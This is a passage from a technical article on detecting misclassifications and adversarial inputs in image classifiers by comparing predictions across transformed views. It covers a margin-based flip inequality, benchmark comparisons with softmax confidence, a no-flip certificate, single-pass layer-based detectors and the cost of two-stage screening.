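Kalita and Singh's inequality explains much of what the extra passes can and cannot add. A label can change only if $\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin on the original and $\Delta$ is the vector of logit changes. To derive this, suppose the model predicts "panda" on the original and "gibbon" on a transformed copy, and let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be the logits for panda and gibbon on the original.

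1. On the original, panda leads every other class by at least the margin, so $z_a - z_b \geq \gamma$.
2. On the view, gibbon has caught up, so $z_b + \Delta_b \geq z_a + \Delta_a$.
3. Rearranging and combining the two gives $\Delta_b - \Delta_a \geq z_a - z_b \geq \gamma$.
4. The left side also has an upper limit:

$$\Delta_b - \Delta_a \leq |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b| \leq \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

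The middle inequality in step 4 holds because two numbers with a given sum of squares have the largest total when they are equal. The last one holds because changes in the other logits can only make the vector longer. Together, steps 3 and 4 give the inequality.

For example, suppose the margin is 1.5 and a blur changes the logits for panda, gibbon and bear by −0.5, +0.6 and +0.1. The length of this change is 0.79. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.11, which is less than the margin, so the blur cannot flip the label.

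The inequality holds for any classifier and any transformation, but only in one direction. For example, if a view raises all three logits by 3, the change has a length of 5.2, but the prediction stays exactly the same.

### Why normal images gain so little

The original forward pass already gives the margin. The extra passes add only how the logits change when the input is transformed, so disagreement between the copies can identify wrong predictions better than the original logits only if those changes differ between right and wrong predictions.

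Kalita and Singh state this as a redundancy condition. Let $Z$ be 1 if the prediction is right, $z$ the logits on the original, $S$ the share of views that keep the label and $D$ the average change in confidence. If the logit changes are independent of $Z$ once $z$ is known, then

$$P(Z = 1 \mid z, S, D) = P(Z = 1 \mid z)$$

Imagine 1,000 images with identical logits, 800 of which the model classifies correctly. If the views move the right and wrong predictions alike, 80% of the unstable predictions are right, and so are 80% of the stable ones. Knowing which are stable doesn't help. In that case, no score that uses stability can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone. (Softmax confidence may not be that best score, so disagreement could still beat it in principle.)

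Kalita and Singh's comparison within groups of images with similar margins, described earlier, tests this condition directly. The size of the logit change barely separated wrong predictions from right ones (AUROC 0.515), and it did better than guessing in only 37 of 84 runs. The test left out groups with fewer than five wrong predictions, so it provides little evidence about rare, confident mistakes. In a separate test on predictions with at least 90% confidence, the combined label-and-confidence score found mistakes with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

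Comparisons on whole datasets give the same result. The table shows how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones on normal images. "Frozen" networks keep their ImageNet weights and get only a new final layer.

| Models | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, combined disagreement score | Disagreement did better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0 of 16 model-dataset pairs |
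| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 6 of 36 runs |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 3 of 42 runs |
| Thirteen frozen architectures on CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0 of 39 runs |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0 of 36 runs |

For the frozen convolutional networks, the deficit is 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Disagreement did not help as a supplement either. AUROC fell by 0.001 when the share of stable labels and the change in confidence were added to a model that already used confidence and the margin.

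All this concerns ordinary mistakes on normal images. The redundancy condition fails under attack, because an attacked image and a normal one can produce the same logits but very different ones once both are blurred. This is why disagreement detected uninformed PGD so much better than confidence did on the CIFAR-10 networks.

### Noisy images are an exception

Noise can make a model's confidence unreliable even without an attacker. Kalita and Singh tested the same 14 CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression. Across all 19 kinds, confidence detected mistakes slightly better than the combined disagreement score (AUROC 0.835 against 0.828). But on the four kinds of noise, the combined score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. On those noisy pictures, the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points.

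Combining disagreement with confidence helped even more, but it needed the right training data. A small model learned from labeled pictures how to weigh the two kinds of measurement, and its gain on noisy pictures, compared with using confidence measurements alone, depended on which pictures those were:

| Labeled pictures used to learn the combination | Change in AUROC on noisy pictures |
|---|---|
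| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| All other kinds of damage, including other noise | +0.067 |
| Undamaged pictures only | +0.009 |
| Other kinds of damage, but no noise | +0.002 |

Kalita and Singh conclude that disagreement helps only under a kind of damage that someone has already observed and labeled. This is true of the learned combination, but the plain disagreement score beat the margin on noise without any labels. It trailed the margin by about 0.04 on blurred pictures, so an operator still has to know which kind of damage is present. An operator whose camera is noisy at night could reasonably switch to a blur view after dark.

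Softmax confidence works better than the disagreement score for monitoring a whole stream of images. When Kalita and Singh estimated a model's accuracy on damaged images without labels, a method based on confidence was off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.4 for the same method using the disagreement score.

### Mistakes that stay stable

A stable prediction can still be wrong. The frozen networks that Kalita and Singh trained on retinal scans were right on 57% to 66% of test images, but their average consistency was between 0.93 and 0.95. Many of their wrong answers hardly changed under the six transformations.

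This is partly because class frequencies differed between training and testing. Normal retinas made up 47.2% of the training scans, and scans with drusen (small deposits under the retina) made up 8.0%, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. A model trained on the skewed data rarely predicts drusen, and a small rotation or blur does not correct this bias. A frozen ResNet-18 recognized 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions.

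A simple correction adds the following amount to the logit of each class $k$:

$$\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{test}}(k)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(k)}$$

Here $\pi(k)$ is the share of images that belong to class $k$. The correction is $\ln(0.25/0.08)$, or 1.14, for drusen and $\ln(0.25/0.472)$, or −0.64, for normal retinas, so drusen gains 1.78 relative to normal. Across all the models in this experiment, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between average consistency and accuracy.

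The correction adds the same constants to the logits of the original and every view, so the logit changes between them stay the same. A detector that measures only those changes therefore gives the same score before and after the correction, even when the correction turns a wrong answer into the right one.

Kalita and Singh then produced the problem deliberately by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from a CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting model recognized birds and cats only 9% of the time, but it kept its label on 82% of their views. Correcting for the class frequencies removed most of the resulting gap. On the retinal scans, more than half of the gap remained, and neither training the final layer for longer nor training a network from scratch on retinal scans eliminated it. The cause of the remaining gap is still unknown.

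An under-trained model can look just as dependable, as the earlier example of a classification layer stopped after 50 training steps showed. Comparing the model's average confidence with its accuracy exposes the problem. Testing on a modest set of labeled images and reporting accuracy for each class would have revealed both this fault and the missed drusen, with no extra forward passes once the model is deployed.

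### Fewer views

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer views. The earlier comparison of TriScore's views showed that the mirror image alone can do as well as mirroring plus cropping, with two forward passes instead of three.

*A Few Large Shifts* offers stronger evidence that one good view can be enough. Its Logit-layer Testing uses normal images to learn transformations that change the network's intermediate features but barely affect its output. The score rises when the output changes a lot relative to those features. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.981 over five uninformed attacks on CIFAR-10, and using one learned transformation instead of four changed that average by only 0.0001.

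A detector that compares labels can also stop early. If it flags an input only when more than half of six views change the class, it can stop once three views have kept the class, because the remaining three can't change the decision. This halves the number of extra passes for most normal inputs. However, the views have to run one after another or in small groups, so stopping early improves throughput but increases latency.

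If a system already runs the model on several views for another purpose, measuring disagreement adds almost no computation. Leaving disagreement out of TriScore saves little more than some arithmetic, because the remaining boundary score still uses all three views, although Gursoy and Mansard recommend that version as a way to reduce computation for unfamiliar images. Similarly, a service that averages its predictions over several views to improve accuracy can compute a disagreement score from the same outputs.

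### A no-flip certificate from one pass

The flip inequality also gives a rule for predicting, from a single pass, that mild transformations won't change the label. Kalita and Singh call it a no-flip certificate:

1. Take $n$ normal images. They don't need labels.
2. Run all the views on each image, find the largest logit change, and multiply its length by $\sqrt{2}$. Call the result $R$.
3. Choose a tolerance $\beta$, and set the cutoff to the $m$-th smallest $R$, where $m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$.
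4. Run the model once on each new input, and certify the prediction if its margin exceeds the cutoff.

With 1,000 images and a tolerance of 5%, the cutoff is the 951st smallest value. With six transformed views of each image, finding the cutoff takes 7,000 forward passes, but this only has to be done once.

A certified prediction can flip only if the new input's own $R$ is above the cutoff. By the same argument about ranks that supports conformal calibration, this happens for at most a share $\beta$ of normal inputs. Hence

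$$P(\text{certified and flips}) \leq \beta$$

At a tolerance of 5%, the rule certified 23.2% of images across the 84 runs. Only 0.02% of all images were certified and then had their predictions flip, and the worst run had 0.3%. The certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. So the rule can pick out dependable predictions with little computation, although a plain margin cutoff chosen with labeled data would do the same.

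The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it limits the share of all inputs that are certified and whose predictions flip. On CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images for the frozen convolutional networks, so that share would have stayed below 5% even if every certified prediction had flipped. The guarantee means little unless the tolerance is well below the share of certified images. On STL-10, the rule certified 63.5% of images for the vision transformers, which had wider margins relative to their logit changes.

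The certificate doesn't help against attacks, because attacked images don't come from the same source as the calibration images, so the proof doesn't apply to them. An attacked image deep inside the wrong class has a large margin, so the rule may certify it even if a blur would change its label.

### Looking for inconsistent layers

A detector can also save passes by looking for a mismatch between the network's layers during a single pass. *A Few Large Shifts* is based on the idea that an attack changes the representation abruptly at a few layers. It compared normal images with altered versions in 12 combinations of dataset and network. The difference between their representations grew unusually fast somewhere in the network for 87.5% of attacked images, but for only 3.6% of images with a harmless crop, flip or noise.

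A working detector doesn't have the unaltered version to compare with. The single-pass method, Recovery Testing, instead trains small networks on normal images to reconstruct the earlier layers' representations from the last one. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the squared reconstruction errors at $n$ layers, the score is

$$\big(\ln n - H\big)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} e_k\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. The first factor grows when a few layers account for most of the error, and the second grows with the average error. But if the average error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so concentrating the error in fewer layers lowers the score instead of raising it.

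The AUROC results against uninformed attacks were:

| Method | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: Square | ImageNet: FGSM | ImageNet: PGD | ImageNet: C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery Testing, one pass | 0.969 | 0.854 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Logit-layer Testing, with transformed copies | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.941 |

The single-pass method is competitive on every attack in the table except Square. However, it requires access to the network's internal layers and training new reconstruction networks for each classifier, though these can be small. On ResNet-110, reconstruction networks with 4% as many parameters as the classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 against PGD on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.998 for networks about 70 times larger. Shrinking them reduced AUROC more on a MobileNet, where cutting the overhead from 189% to 13% lowered it from 0.974 to 0.893.

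RLT, which combines both methods, also flags images with harmless changes. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it flagged 35.0% of normal pictures with strong noise and 78.8% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on similar pictures brought both rates back to about 5%. RLT's weakness against informed attackers, described earlier, is another reason to treat it as a low-compute filter rather than a complete defense.

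### Screening in two stages

A cheap score can decide which inputs get the full check. If it passes on a share $r$ of inputs, and the full check uses K views, the average number of forward passes is

$$1 + rK$$

With six views and $r = 0.1$, that is 1.6 passes instead of 7.

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, and the disagreement check alone catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of normal inputs. A single-pass score based on internal features is then added before the check and sends it 94% of attacks and 10% of normal inputs. Difficult normal pictures tend to set off both checks, so assume the disagreement check flags 10% of the normal inputs that reach it, instead of 5%, and still catches 90% of the attacks that reach it.

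The last row of the table is for a screen that uses low softmax confidence instead and passes on the least confident 10% of normal inputs. This row uses the AUROC of 0.105 that Kalita and Singh measured for confidence under PGD at 4/255.

| Arrangement | Forward passes per day | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views for every input | 7.0 million | 90 | 50,000 |
| Feature score, then views | 1.6 million | 85 | 10,000 |
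| Low confidence, then views | 1.6 million | fewer than 12 | up to 50,000 |

Screening by features saves 77% of the passes and misses about five more attacks. Screening by low confidence saves just as many passes, but it skips nearly all the attacks because PGD makes the model confident in its wrong answer. The limit of 12 follows from the AUROC. Let $d$ be the share of attacked images that are less confident than the cutoff. Each of them is less confident than at least 90% of normal images, so the AUROC must be at least $0.9d$. Therefore

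$$d \leq \frac{0.105}{0.9} \approx 0.117$$

At 8/255, where the AUROC was 0.023, the limit is 2.6% however good the second stage is, because it can't detect an attack that never reaches it. Low-confidence screening also uses the extra passes on ordinary difficult pictures, where disagreement adds least. Using the no-flip certificate to choose which inputs skip the check would cause the same problem, since it exempts the inputs with the largest margins.

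Even a suitable first stage misses some attacks, which later stages then have no chance to catch. RLT's published results show how this can happen, although RLT is not a single-pass score. At a perturbation size of 8/255, allowing 10% false alarms instead of 5% raised the share of FGSM images caught from 85% to 94%. For AutoAttack, the share rose only from 89% to 90%, and it was no higher than 94% even at 50% false alarms. A first stage therefore needs testing on several attacks, at the threshold it will use in deployment.

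The second threshold needs its own calibration, using normal images that the first stage sends to the second. If the first stage sends 10% of normal images onward, 1,000 calibration images leave only 100 for setting the second threshold.

Screening helps an informed attacker, who can get through by evading either stage. It may be safer to choose inputs for the full check by what is at stake, because an attacker then can't avoid the check without giving up the reward. For example, a bank could run the full check on every photograph that would open an account and skip it for photographs that only help a customer find a form.

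### Which check suits which situation

The numbers of passes below include the original and leave out the one-time work of calibration.

| Situation | Suitable check | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes on normal images | Softmax confidence or margin | 1 |
| The same, with computing power to spare | Confidence averaged over views | 2 or more |
| Images with known sensor noise | Disagreement under a light blur | 2 |
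| Uninformed attacks on a small image model | Embedding displacement over a few different views | 3 to 7 |
| Uninformed attacks, with no time for extra passes | Mahalanobis distance or Recovery Testing | 1 |
| Heavy traffic and rare attacks | A feature-based score, then views for the inputs it flags | About 1.6 with six views, if it flags 10% |
| A few decisions with high stakes | Views for every input that leads to such a decision | K + 1 for those inputs, 1 for the rest |
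| Unfamiliar images that resemble the training data | Softmax confidence or margin | 1 |
| Unfamiliar images that look very different | Distance from the training features | 1, plus any search of stored features |
| Class frequencies that differ from training | Accuracy for each class on labeled images, then corrected logits | 1 |
| Predictions that must survive mild changes to normal images | No-flip certificate | 1 |
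| A system that already averages over views | Disagreement computed from the same outputs | No extra |
| Attackers who know the detector | An adversarially trained classifier, with a detector only as a supplement | 1, plus any for the detector |
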